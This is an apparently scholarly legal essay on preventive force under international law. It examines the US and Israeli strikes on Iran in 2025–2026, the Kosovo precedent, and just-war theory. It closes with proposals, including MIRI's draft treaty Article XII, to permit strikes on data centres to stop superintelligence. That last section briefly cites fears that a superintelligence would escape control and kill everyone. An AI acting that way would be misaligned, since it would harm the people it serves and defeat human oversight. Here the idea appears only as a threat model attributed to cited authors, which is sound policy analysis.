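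Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, replied to Rubinstein in Just Security. His central objection is that an armed conflict can exist regardless of who started it, so its existence cannot give either side a right to use force. He gives the example of Ukraine, where an armed conflict had been under way since Russia took Crimea in 2014, but this did not make Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful.

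The important question is therefore who attacked whom, and Finucane finds Rubinstein's account too vague to answer it. Rubinstein gave several possible dates for the start of the conflict. Both of Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, one of which killed Iranian officials in Damascus. Rubinstein did not identify any Iranian attack on Israel or the United States in the eight months between the war of June 2025 and the new one.

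The administration itself had described that war as over. Trump announced its "Official END" in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed the war between Israel and Iran among eight it said Trump had ended. Finucane adds that if American forces had been in hostilities since June, they would have passed the sixty-day limit that US law sets for hostilities without Congress's approval.

The American letters to the Security Council show how the theory changed. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) reported Iranian attacks on the United States and Israel but used "international armed conflict" only for the fighting between Iran and Israel. It also reserved the right to respond to "future attacks or threats of attacks", which suggests that the United States expected to need a new reason before using force again. The Mission's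 *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) called the new war the latest stage of the conflict reported in June. That letter still discussed the "imminence, gravity and scope" of the Iranian threat, but six weeks later Rubinstein dropped imminence as a justification.

Rubinstein's main authority was the 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan had said that once a state has lawfully used force in self-defence against an armed group, it need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each later strike, provided hostilities have not ended. Rubinstein extended this from armed groups to states, and from imminence to necessity and proportionality. Finucane points out that the US government's 2016 account of its legal position contradicts the second extension. Under that account, force must be necessary and proportionate even in an ongoing armed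 conflict if it could affect the rights of other states.

Some lawyers who accept that the conflict was continuing still reject Rubinstein's conclusion. Schmitt thought in June 2025 that Israel and Iran had plainly been at war for some time. He agreed that a state cannot justify every operation afresh while fighting is more or less continuous. But after a lull, and when the conflict changes in character, he would require the state to show again that force is necessary and proportionate. He thought Israel's turn to nuclear targets in 2025 was such a change. The attack of February 2026 followed a much clearer break in the fighting.

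Ken Watkin, the Canadian forces' former chief lawyer, gives the best defence of the theory in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. He argues that a ceasefire does not end a war, and that lawyers who examine each attack separately miss a campaign Iran has waged for decades, largely through groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis. Dunlap makes a related point about "accumulation of events", the idea that a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack. If the law treated every pause as a fresh start, Iran could strike, stop to rearm, and then strike again.

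This is a good reason to take Iran's record into account, but the ordinary law of self-defence already allows that. A state that has suffered a series of attacks can use them as evidence that another is coming. Under Rubinstein's theory, it would not have to show that another was coming.

Watkin does not go as far as Rubinstein. He favours the approach of Christopher Greenwood and Judith Gardam, under which necessity and proportionality apply throughout a war, and he admits that the American case is weakest on those two requirements. Trump had said in 2025 that the bombing had "completely and totally obliterated" the nuclear threat, so the United States had to explain what had changed. Watkin also doubts that a state defending itself against missiles and a nuclear programme can easily justify seeking unconditional surrender or a new government.

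Israel said its 2025 operation had been proportionate to the Iranian threat and had "ceased once its objectives were achieved". If so, Israel had completed its defence against that threat by the end of June 2025 and needed a new reason to use force in February 2026.

Rubinstein argued in the alternative that the 2026 war was necessary and proportionate because the threat was so large and diplomacy had failed. Finucane replies that Omani mediators had announced technical talks for the week after the attack, and that the United States had itself withdrawn in 2018 from the deal that limited Iran's nuclear work. He adds that failed talks about a nuclear programme do not by themselves create a right of self-defence. Proportionality is also hard to show because the American objectives went far beyond stopping a particular attack. They included destroying Iran's missile production and navy and ensuring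 that Iran would "never have nuclear weapons".

### Fighting on Israel's behalf

The United States justified its bombing of Iran in June 2025 mainly as collective self-defence of Israel. This claim depends on Israel's right of self-defence. If Israel was the attacker on 13 June, Iran was entitled to defend itself, and the United States had no right to bomb Iran for doing so.

Before the American strikes, Schmitt identified a narrow exception. Even if Israel had started the war illegally, Iran could not lawfully respond by attacking Israeli cities, so the United States could help stop those attacks. The exception would cover shooting down missiles, and perhaps bombing their launchers. It would not easily cover bombing Fordow, an enrichment plant that played no part in attacks on Israeli civilians. In its letter, the United States said it had aimed the strike solely at Iran's nuclear programme.

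The United States also has to show that Israel asked for its help. The letters of June 2025 and March 2026 describe close coordination and cooperation with Israel but mention no request, though Rubinstein referred to one in April 2026. Israel very likely wanted American help in both wars, so the omission is a minor weakness compared with the lack of an armed attack.

In 2026 the claim depended even more on the theory that the war had never stopped. D'Alessandra accepts that the United States could lawfully have helped Israel if Israel was still defending itself against Iran and had asked for support. But Shany and Cohen note that the ceasefires with Iran in June 2025 and with Hamas that October, though often broken, had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front. Iran's threats to destroy Israel were grave and long-standing, but the law permits self-defence only against an actual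 or imminent attack, and D'Alessandra found no evidence of one.

In his report to Congress on 2 March 2026, Trump claimed that the strikes were in defence of "our regional allies, including Israel" (*Report 20260302A*, 2026). Iran attacked several of those allies after the war began. They could then defend themselves and ask the United States to help, but those attacks could not justify the earlier American strikes.

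### Expecting retaliation for an ally's attack

On 2 March Rubio gave reporters a different reason for the war. He said the United States knew that Israel was about to attack Iran and believed that Iran would then immediately attack American forces. The United States was "not going to sit there and absorb a blow" before responding, he said. He had reportedly told congressional leaders much the same in secret before the war.

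Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli law professor, calls this "double preemption" in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. Ordinary anticipatory self-defence depends on one forecast, that an enemy is about to attack. Rubio's version requires two, that Israel would attack Iran and that Iran would then attack American bases. If each event had an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both would be only 64 per cent. Lieblich thinks this alone makes it unlikely that the law should recognise such a right.

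Lieblich still takes the idea seriously. One country may be about to attack a second, which has threatened to retaliate by bombing a bystander with no part in their quarrel. The bystander has done nothing wrong and cannot be a lawful target. If the expected first attack is lawful and the bystander has firm intelligence about it, Lieblich accepts that the bystander might in theory strike first at the country threatening it. If the first attack would be illegal, it is less clear which of the two countries the bystander may act against, because the attacker would have provoked the retaliation.

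The United States had planned the war with Israel for months and supplied intelligence for the strike that killed Khamenei, so it was not such a bystander. Lieblich observes that a state in this position helps create the danger it claims to pre-empt. If the United States feared retaliation, it could have withdrawn from the plan, and as Israel's main arms supplier it could have pressed Israel not to attack. It therefore had a peaceful way to avoid the danger and could not claim that force was necessary.

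Iran did retaliate against American bases, as forecast, but the United States had already attacked Iran. Trump contradicted Rubio within hours, and Rubio later withdrew the claim. Neither the March letter to the Security Council nor Rubinstein's statement relies on it.

### Lawyers and governments

On 2 April 2026 more than a hundred international law experts in the United States published a letter about the war. They included professors, former government legal advisers and military lawyers, according to Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). They called the attack a "clear violation of the United Nations Charter" and warned of possible war crimes in how the war was being fought (extract in UNHR 2026).

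Their letter is good evidence of what most specialists think, but it does not settle the law. States make the law, and governments were more divided than the experts.

In June 2025 about twenty Arab and Muslim-majority states, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, condemned Israel's attack. The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, China, India and Russia, declared in July that the strikes on Iran violated international law and the UN Charter. The G7 leaders, by contrast, affirmed on 16 June that Israel "has a right to defend itself" and called Iran the main source of instability in the region.

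Watkin describes the reactions in 2026 as equivocal. Russia, China, Spain, Italy, France and Switzerland opposed the attack. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and NATO's secretary general supported it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the strikes violated the Charter.

Britain at first refused to support the American strikes, citing international law. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it let the United States use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against missile sites that Iran was using to strike countries in the region. Watkin doubts that Britain can separate this defensive action from joining the attack on Iran, because it would be in an armed conflict with Iran either way. That is true under the law of armed conflict, but the British position makes sense as a view about when states may resort to force, because a state may lawfully defend a country that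 Iran has attacked without endorsing the war that led to the attack.

The Security Council condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours in Resolution 2817 of March 2026. The condemnation had a sound legal basis, because even if Iran was the victim of aggression, it could use force only against the states attacking it. Iran could argue that these included some of its neighbours, because they had let the United States attack from their territory, which the 1974 UN definition of aggression treats as aggression by the host. But it would have to prove this for each state, and it could not justify hitting civilian targets in any of them.

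This does not mean that the Council thought the original attack lawful. The United States can veto any resolution that condemns its own conduct, so the Council could criticise only one side. In 1981 the United States had not carried out the Osirak raid and was willing to vote for a resolution condemning it. The Council's failure to condemn the attacks of 2025 and 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence about the law than its unanimous vote in 1981.

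### Whether mild reactions can change custom

Shany and Cohen suggested that the mild and sometimes supportive Western reactions reflected wider dissatisfaction with the rules on force. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton answered them in *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, published by Stanford FSI. According to Watkin, they argued that the United States and Israel could have sought support in the Security Council or the General Assembly if they had thought other states would accept their position. Watkin replies that the UN has been unable or unwilling to deal with Iran. That may explain why a government would avoid the UN, but it does not show that other states accept a right to act without it.

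A state's support for a war is weak evidence that it considers the war lawful. Canada's government first backed the aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, but Prime Minister Mark Carney later called the attack "inconsistent with international law". It would therefore have been a mistake to count Canada's first statement as support for a new legal rule. Most of the attack's other supporters also avoided calling it lawful, and governments had reasons to stay on good terms with the United States whatever they thought of its legal case.

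The G7 statement of 2025 is better evidence of a change, because self-defence is a legal term and the leaders used it three days after Israel struck first. It may show that seven influential governments now accept a broad idea of imminence. But it could also be a general reminder that Israel may defend itself, particularly as Iranian missiles were then falling on Israeli cities. The leaders did not explain why the attack of 13 June met the conditions of self-defence.

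Accepting the attackers' arguments in full would not mean accepting a right to destroy weapons programmes. In 2025 Israel said it faced an imminent attack, and in 2026 the United States said it was continuing an old war. Both appealed to existing exceptions to the ban on force, and under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, such appeals tend to confirm the ban. At most, these cases could stretch the exceptions by loosening the meaning of imminence or making it harder to say when a war has ended.

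Rubinstein went further in a footnote, writing that the "last effective opportunity" to protect civilians from a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come before it obtained the weapon, and that the law cannot require a state to wait longer. That is close to a right of preventive force against nuclear programmes. But the United States did not rest its case on that argument, and a footnote by one government's lawyer would need wide and explicit support from other states before it could begin to change customary law. Even the support of a large Western bloc would not be enough, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm.

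## Whether an illegal strike can be legitimate

A government that bombs its neighbour's anthrax plant before any attack is imminent, and without the Security Council's authorisation, breaks the UN Charter. Its defenders might concede that the raid was illegal but still call it legitimate, meaning that there are good moral or political reasons to accept it. "Legitimate" can also mean only that other governments accept the act. That is a weaker claim, because governments sometimes tolerate an unjustified war to stay on good terms with the state that started it.

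### From Kosovo to weapons programmes

The phrase "illegal but legitimate" comes from the Kosovo war. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The allies did not ask the Security Council for authorisation because they expected Russia and China to veto it. Two days into the campaign, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing.

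Sweden initiated an independent commission on the Kosovo war, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. In 2000, it found the war illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because NATO had exhausted diplomacy and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The commission wanted to bring law and morality together, and it proposed criteria for future humanitarian interventions.

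In *A Duty to Prevent*, the American foreign policy scholars Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) extend this kind of reasoning to weapons of mass destruction. They argue that the loss of life is equally senseless whether a ruler executes people over many years or kills them all in an instant.

The harm from a weapons programme may be equal, but it is much less certain. In Kosovo people were already dying, and refugees could describe what had happened to them. An unused weapon has no victims and may never have any. A humanitarian intervention can also stop when the killing stops, whereas a government that bombs a weapons plant may want to strike again whenever the other state rebuilds. Even the British doctrine behind the 2018 strikes on Syria requires that people already be suffering.

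In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004), a former Australian foreign minister, says that the UN Charter offers no real basis for stopping atrocities inside a state, but that it has clear rules on threats between states and that only their scope is in dispute. He overstates the contrast, since the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011. But he is right that the Charter's drafters dealt directly with one state's fear of another. A government that bombs a weapons plant is therefore overriding the rules they wrote, and cannot claim that they overlooked its problem.

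### The argument from self-preservation

A threatened government may prefer an argument about saving its own people. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen discuss one in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). In the nineteenth century, many writers treated self-preservation as an absolute right that came before a state's other legal duties. Governments used it to justify preventive attacks and interventions in their neighbours' affairs. Most international lawyers think the Charter replaced it. A modern version would go like this:

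1. The threat is to the state's existence.
2. The Security Council, which ought to deal with the threat, is blocked.
3. The law makes the state wait until an attack is imminent, when it may be too late.
4. No law can oblige a state to accept its own destruction, so the ban on force does not bind it here.

For the first premise, Shany and Cohen have in mind Israel's fear of Iran. They know of no modern state besides Iran that has called for another's destruction so openly and for so long while spending so much on the means to achieve it. But many states can say that their existence is in danger. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, in a reply also published in Just Security, mention Ukraine, Taiwan and many of the states around Israel. They think such states are safest when others insist on the limits on force. The premise also requires a threat to destroy the state. An attack that killed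 a million people might not do that, though a frightened government is unlikely to give the distinction much thought.

Unless the Security Council has voted, the second premise does not distinguish a Council blocked by a single veto from a Council that is simply unpersuaded. Dannenbaum and Hamilton say that the United States and Israel sought no vote on attacking Iran and would have fallen short of the nine votes needed even without a veto. They find it plausible that the General Assembly could support force when a veto blocks the Council. But the Assembly's 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution does not cover a mere threat, so that route may not help against a weapon that has not been used.

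The third premise is partly true. A state that waits may be too late to stop a hidden weapon, but it can still impose sanctions, exclude its enemy from international organisations, mount cyber operations that fall short of force, and prepare its defences.

Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that obeying the law could have terrible consequences. The fourth adds that a state may break the law when it judges that its survival is at stake. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that the invasion of neutral Belgium broke international law, but that necessity knows no law. He said France had been ready to invade. If claiming necessity were enough to set aside a rule against war, the rule would restrain very few governments, because those that start wars usually say they have no choice. Modern law recognises a narrower version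 of the argument, the plea of necessity, but it cannot excuse aggression.

### What the court said about survival

Supporters of the self-preservation argument can cite one passage from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. The court answered that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict. But in paragraph 97 it said it could not reach a definitive conclusion about their use "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's "very survival" at stake.

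In paragraph 97, the court thus left open which weapons a state may use once it is already entitled to defend itself. The paragraph does not address when that entitlement begins. In paragraph 96, the court had linked every state's right to survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51". It also held unanimously that nuclear force is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. A state fighting for its existence therefore still has to show that it is acting in self-defence.

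The passage has little authority even on nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the finding that contains it, which passed only on the president's casting vote. The seven opponents were also divided, since three of them had voted against the court's finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons exists and the other four had supported it. Part of the court's difficulty was that it lacked facts, because states that defended limited nuclear strikes had not specified when such strikes would be justified or shown that they would not escalate.

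Shany and Cohen suggest that one could read paragraph 97 as a rare glimpse of the old right of self-preservation. The unanimous finding on Article 51 makes that reading hard to accept. The fourteen judges disagreed about what a state may do in an extreme case of self-defence, but none voted to let it act outside self-defence.

### The exchange over Iran

In March 2026, Shany and Cohen tried to explain why many Western governments had reacted mildly to an attack on Iran that most international lawyers considered illegal. They think Iran had lost its standing with many governments by killing thousands of protesters that January and then attacking its neighbours. On their account, some governments may have reasoned as they did over Kosovo. Belgium's foreign minister came close to saying so when he said that the operation did not comply with the norms but was "justified for global security".

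Neither author endorses the two ideas. They warn that legitimacy without law depends on each leader's morality, and that any state could abuse a right of self-preservation. They would rather have international institutions deal with threats before they become existential. But they fear that if the Security Council keeps failing to do this, states with the power to act alone will abandon the system.

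David Wolfson, the British Conservatives' shadow attorney general, draws a bolder conclusion from that failure. Sharon (2026), in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*, quotes him as writing that if international law restrains democracies but cannot restrain Iranian terrorism, it will have become "a fundamentally immoral system of law". If he is right about the failure, that is a good reason to change how the Council works, but it does not settle which governments may act in the Council's place, or against whom.

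Dannenbaum and Hamilton reject both ideas. They argue that a state which breaks a rule on principle offers a new rule that other states may also use, and that neither the United States nor Israel offered one. Neither government presented the war as a way to stop atrocities or limited it to that aim. Dannenbaum and Hamilton conclude that Shany and Cohen's argument would let the tacit support of some Western states legitimise aggression.

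That criticism is harsh on two writers who were mainly explaining why governments behaved as they did, and who stated their reservations. It does apply to anyone who treats the mild reactions as a justification, because they show at most that some governments accepted the war. The two pairs of writers disagree less about the Security Council. Dannenbaum and Hamilton blame much of the Council's failure on the veto, and want states to reform it or turn more often to the General Assembly.

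### Attacking people who have not attacked

Philosophers in the just-war tradition, which judges wars by moral standards, have a longer-running argument about prevention. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the usual starting point. Walzer thought Webster's test in the *Caroline* letters was too strict, and allowed a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat". Such a threat requires an evident intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He called Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt a clear case of "legitimate anticipation" (quoted in Borowski, *Preventive Use of Force and the Just War Theory*, 2013), even though he thought Egypt had probably not intended to attack immediately.

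Walzer objected to wars against distant threats. European kings used to fight to stop rivals from becoming too strong, because they believed an early war would be less destructive than a late one. Walzer replied that this reasoning leads to endless wars, since power is always shifting and somebody always has a reason to fear the shift. He also did not count a leader's boasts as a threat without some material preparation.

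The anthrax plant meets part of this test. Growing bacteria for bombs is active preparation, and waiting may increase the risk. Intent is harder to show, because the neighbour may want the bombs only to deter an attack. Walzer's test allows an earlier strike than the law does, but it still requires evidence of the neighbour's intent.

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that preventive force can be justified. They start from the basic rights of all people and ask why a state may stop a massacre in progress but never prevent one. They accept that acting early means acting on poorer information. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 Germany was much harder to stop.

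*Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, a 2005 reply in *Ethics & International Affairs*, raises a basic objection to preventive war. Killing in self-defence is normally justified because the attacker is liable to it, meaning that his own actions have removed his usual protection. Defenders of preventive war must explain how people can be liable when their aggression is only expected.

Buchanan and Keohane point to the criminal law of conspiracy, under which people may be punished for planning a crime they never carry out. The comparison fits the neighbour's leaders fairly well, since they have already done wrong by making a weapon that their country promised never to make, but it is a poor fit for the night watchman or for a technician who believes she is making vaccine. Courts also try conspirators before punishing them, whereas a raid kills whoever is in the building. Those deaths have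 to be defended differently, as an unavoidable side effect of preventing something far worse, and that defence is only as good as the evidence that something far worse was coming.

### A duty to prevent

*A Duty to Prevent*, by Feinstein and Slaughter, argued for changing the rules themselves. It drew on the "responsibility to protect", a principle that Evans's international commission had proposed in 2001. Under that principle, each state must protect its own people, and if it fails, the responsibility passes to other states acting through the UN. The paper proposed a matching duty to stop certain governments from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

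The duty would apply to rulers with no internal checks on their power, and to sponsors of terrorism. It would cover governments that cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention and similar treaties, leave them, or exploit their gaps. The burden of proof would shift from the states that suspect a government to the government itself. Most measures would be peaceful, such as sanctions, security guarantees or a ban on joining civilian nuclear projects. Feinstein and Slaughter would allow force only after states had tried every alternative that was not futile, only at the smallest scale that would work, and only if it was unlikely to make matters worse.

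The Security Council would be the preferred enforcer. If it could not act, the regional organisation closest to the danger would come next, then another regional organisation, such as NATO. A single state or a willing coalition could act only after trying all of these in good faith.

Evans did not oppose preventive force in principle, which gives his criticism more weight. He objected to judging governments by what they are instead of what they do, and thought the law should treat Norway and North Korea alike. Feinstein and Slaughter answer that outsiders may discover a closed society's weapons too late. But the United States and Britain both developed biological weapons as democracies, so openness is no guarantee against such programmes. The duty also exempts strong states. Feinstein and Slaughter say it would apply to Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not to China, even under Mao, because it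 must be limited to cases where it can do some good.

Evans also thought they set the standard of proof too low and would let states bypass the Council too easily. He proposed that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence for it, the more multilateral support a state should need. His own commission's principle allowed military action only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that was under way or about to begin. He worried most that governments would reject this principle if they saw it as a step towards wars over suspected weapons.

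Slaughter later put more emphasis on getting permission. Her *The duty to prevent*, written after American inspectors had failed to find the expected weapons in Iraq, compares an intervening state to police officers who need a warrant. This comparison fits poorly with the 2004 list, which ends with unilateral action.

### Approval before and review after

Buchanan and Keohane propose holding states accountable for their use of preventive force. A state that wanted to use such force would first enter a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree that, if the Council approved and it attacked, an impartial body would afterwards check whether its claims had been accurate and its force proportionate.

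If the review found the attack unjustified, the attackers might owe compensation and lose much of their say over any territory they occupied. If it found the attack justified, the states that had opposed it would face penalties. If the Council blocked a state's proposal to attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would follow similar procedures.

The proposal addresses some of the ways a powerful state might avoid payment or review. The state could refuse to pay, so its money would be held in escrow from the start, as in the 1981 agreements between the United States and Iran that ended their hostage crisis. It could also veto the review, so the Council would agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, where no veto applies. The second measure is fragile because the permanent members also claim a veto over whether a vote is procedural.

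Powerful states might accept Buchanan and Keohane's scheme because approval brings help from other countries. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Security Council had authorised. The Council did not authorise the 2003 invasion, and when Buchanan and Keohane wrote, the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of its cost. Banta (2018) counts their scheme among the most sophisticated attempts to justify preventive war without permitting too much of it.

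However good the review's procedures are, investigators can establish only whether the neighbour had anthrax bombs, not whether it would ever have dropped them. Suppose one government votes against the raid because it doubts that the bombs exist, and another because it believes the neighbour wants them only as a deterrent. If the bombs turn out to be real, the first government was wrong, but the second may have been right and the scheme could still punish it.

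The democratic coalition raises a different problem because it can act after a veto. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought it safer for the Council to stop working when great powers clash sharply. A coalition that goes ahead anyway bypasses this safeguard, possibly to act against a nuclear power's ally. Buchanan and Keohane later came to doubt the coalition too, and preferred to let a state authorise intervention on its own territory in advance, but a government with a secret weapons plant is unlikely to do that.

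### A pandemic weapon and a veto

Suppose the neighbour's plant is growing a contagious virus instead of anthrax, and the virus has been altered to defeat existing vaccines. Several foreign laboratories have tested samples that a defector brought out, and nobody seriously doubts the results. Sanctions have failed and the neighbour refuses inspection. Eleven members of the Security Council vote to authorise a strike, but one permanent member vetoes the resolution. There is no sign that the neighbour is about to use the virus.

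A strike would still be illegal, because the Security Council has not authorised it and no attack is imminent. The argument that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was illegal but legitimate supports a strike less than it seems to, because that intervention responded to suffering already under way, and in this case nobody is suffering yet. Eleven votes in the Council would, however, show far more support than the United States and Britain could find for using force against Iraq in 2003.

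The first three premises of the self-preservation argument are stronger here than they were for Iran in 2026, because a pandemic could threaten every country and the Council is blocked. But any state could still use the argument to exempt itself from the law, including the neighbour if it learned that bombers were on their way.

For Walzer, the open question would be whether the neighbour intends to attack. A virus that spreads between people would probably come back to the country that released it, so the neighbour may never mean to use it. If spies found that the neighbour was secretly giving its army a new vaccine, that would be much better evidence of a plan to attack than the plant itself.

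Feinstein and Slaughter's duty would apply if the neighbour were a closed dictatorship, and might eventually permit a coalition to strike. It would not apply if an elected government with a free press had made the same virus. Their rule against making matters worse could forbid the raid in either case, since a bomb that failed to burn the whole stock might start the pandemic.

Buchanan and Keohane's scheme suits this case best, because other governments have already examined the evidence and the attacker would have money at stake. It would need adjusting so that the government gives reviewers its evidence before the raid, because a fire hot enough to destroy the virus would also destroy the samples they need. It is also unclear who could penalise a permanent member for a mistaken veto.

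The answer is less certain under Evans's sliding scale. The evidence is strong, but because no attack is imminent, he would want wide support. In 2004 he insisted that even a regional organisation should have the Council's endorsement, if only afterwards, and the same veto could block that endorsement too.

If the government strikes anyway, it does less damage to the law by admitting the breach than by inventing a right that every other state could then claim. A court can find that a state broke the law and still treat it leniently. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice ruled that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, but held that this declaration was sufficient satisfaction and ordered no compensation. Britain had only swept mines, however, and a government whose raid killed people would probably owe compensation. The neighbour would also have suffered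 an armed attack and could lawfully use force in self-defence, but could not lawfully use the virus.

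## Proposals to use force against AI development

Some writers want governments to be as willing to bomb a data centre as a weapons plant. They hope to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres that an air force could find and destroy.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for *Time* magazine. He wrote that if a country outside an international ban was assembling such chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Two more detailed proposals followed in 2025: a draft treaty that permits such strikes and a deterrence strategy that needs no treaty.

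### Losing control and losing power

The treaty's supporters mainly fear that nobody could control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one built anywhere with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI is far too high. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, says many experts put the chance at around that level.

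The other fear is that the developer would keep control of its AI. If only one government had superintelligence, it might learn to track its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down all their missiles, and could then do whatever it wanted to those rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this a "strategic monopoly".

These fears lead to different legal claims. A government that fears an uncontrolled AI has an argument closer to the plea of necessity, which concerns a grave peril from any source. It is not accusing the developer of planning an attack, since the developer's own people would die too. A government that fears domination will probably claim self-defence, because it expects a rival to coerce or attack it later.

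Which projects a government has reason to attack also depends on what it fears. If it fears that nobody can control the resulting AI, an ally's project is as dangerous as an enemy's, and the government undermines its own argument if it bombs a foreign data centre while training similar models at home. A government worried only about domination could consistently do both.

### What Article XII permits

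*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, is an illustration by writers who describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetical steps). Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many.

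Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" work aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty. "Imminently" refers to the start of the work, not to an attack. The party would not have to prove that aim for unauthorised training above the limits, which under Article II "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

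Protective Actions are meant to be a last resort. A party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover most cases, because the drafters justify early action on the grounds that the threat develops quickly.

The permitted measures include sabotaging a project by hacking it, seizing chips, and destroying hardware by military action. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a party may not use them to annex territory or change a regime. The party must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because it forbids an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires the attack.

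When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This is a real safeguard, since Israel took more than ten years to admit bombing al-Kibar. The action must end once the treaty's agency certifies that the work has stopped, once the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or once the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated.

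An Executive Council would then review the action. If it found the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could call for sanctions or make the offender give up AI hardware. The council would have fifteen members, including the Security Council's five permanent members, but it would decide by majority, with no vetoes. Parties would not need its approval before striking, whereas Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive force would have required both prior approval and later review.

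The treaty also allows Protective Actions against countries that never join. Under Article XV, a party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it later seems to be working on superintelligence, it is still a lawful target under the treaty.

MIRI's version of November 2025 kept Article XII almost unchanged. The institute was still promoting that version the following May in its *Summary* (2026). The main difference is that the United States and China would initially be in charge, as the only members of the Executive Council. The Council would approve amendments and inspections of suspected sites by consensus. If reviews of Protective Actions also needed consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

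Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They spell it out because they think their agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will happen to a violator. Putting the power to use force in writing also lets them limit it.

Proponents cite as precedents the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII, the sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, Operation Desert Fox and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Security Council's measures do not show that individual states can act without its authorisation. The other cases show that governments sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but not that a treaty can make it lawful.

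### Agreeing in advance to be attacked

A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, as governments do when they invite allied troops to fight rebels. Article XII would require a more unusual kind of consent, in which a government agrees today that others may bomb its data centres in ten years, when a later government might object.

The best-known comparison is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. African governments thus accepted that outsiders might send troops into their countries against their will. But the decision to intervene belongs to the Assembly of all the members' leaders. Article XII lets any single party decide, and it covers work that has not yet harmed anyone.

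The Union has never used the power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit it. Burundi refused, and the Union's leaders dropped the plan the next month. Lawyers still disagree about whether such an intervention would also need the UN Security Council's authorisation under Article 53 of the UN Charter.

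The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to Article XII, because it lets a single state act. Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey relied on this when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece. Cyprus replied that "action" could not include force, because the Charter forbids it. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still there. Article XII's limits on occupation might not prevent a similar outcome.

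Some lawyers think such advance consent is valid if the treaty states clearly what it allows. Others think that a government's present refusal always overrides an earlier promise, and that no state can waive the protection of a peremptory norm. The International Court of Justice held that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without any formality, though that consent was not a treaty commitment of this kind. Force under Article XII therefore has an arguable legal basis against a current party, but a weak one if that party's government objects at the time of the strike.

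Article VII of the November version uses consent in a much safer way. It allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify how their owner is using them. A country that had agreed to install such chips could hardly call disabling them an armed attack. This would work only for chips that inspectors had already found.

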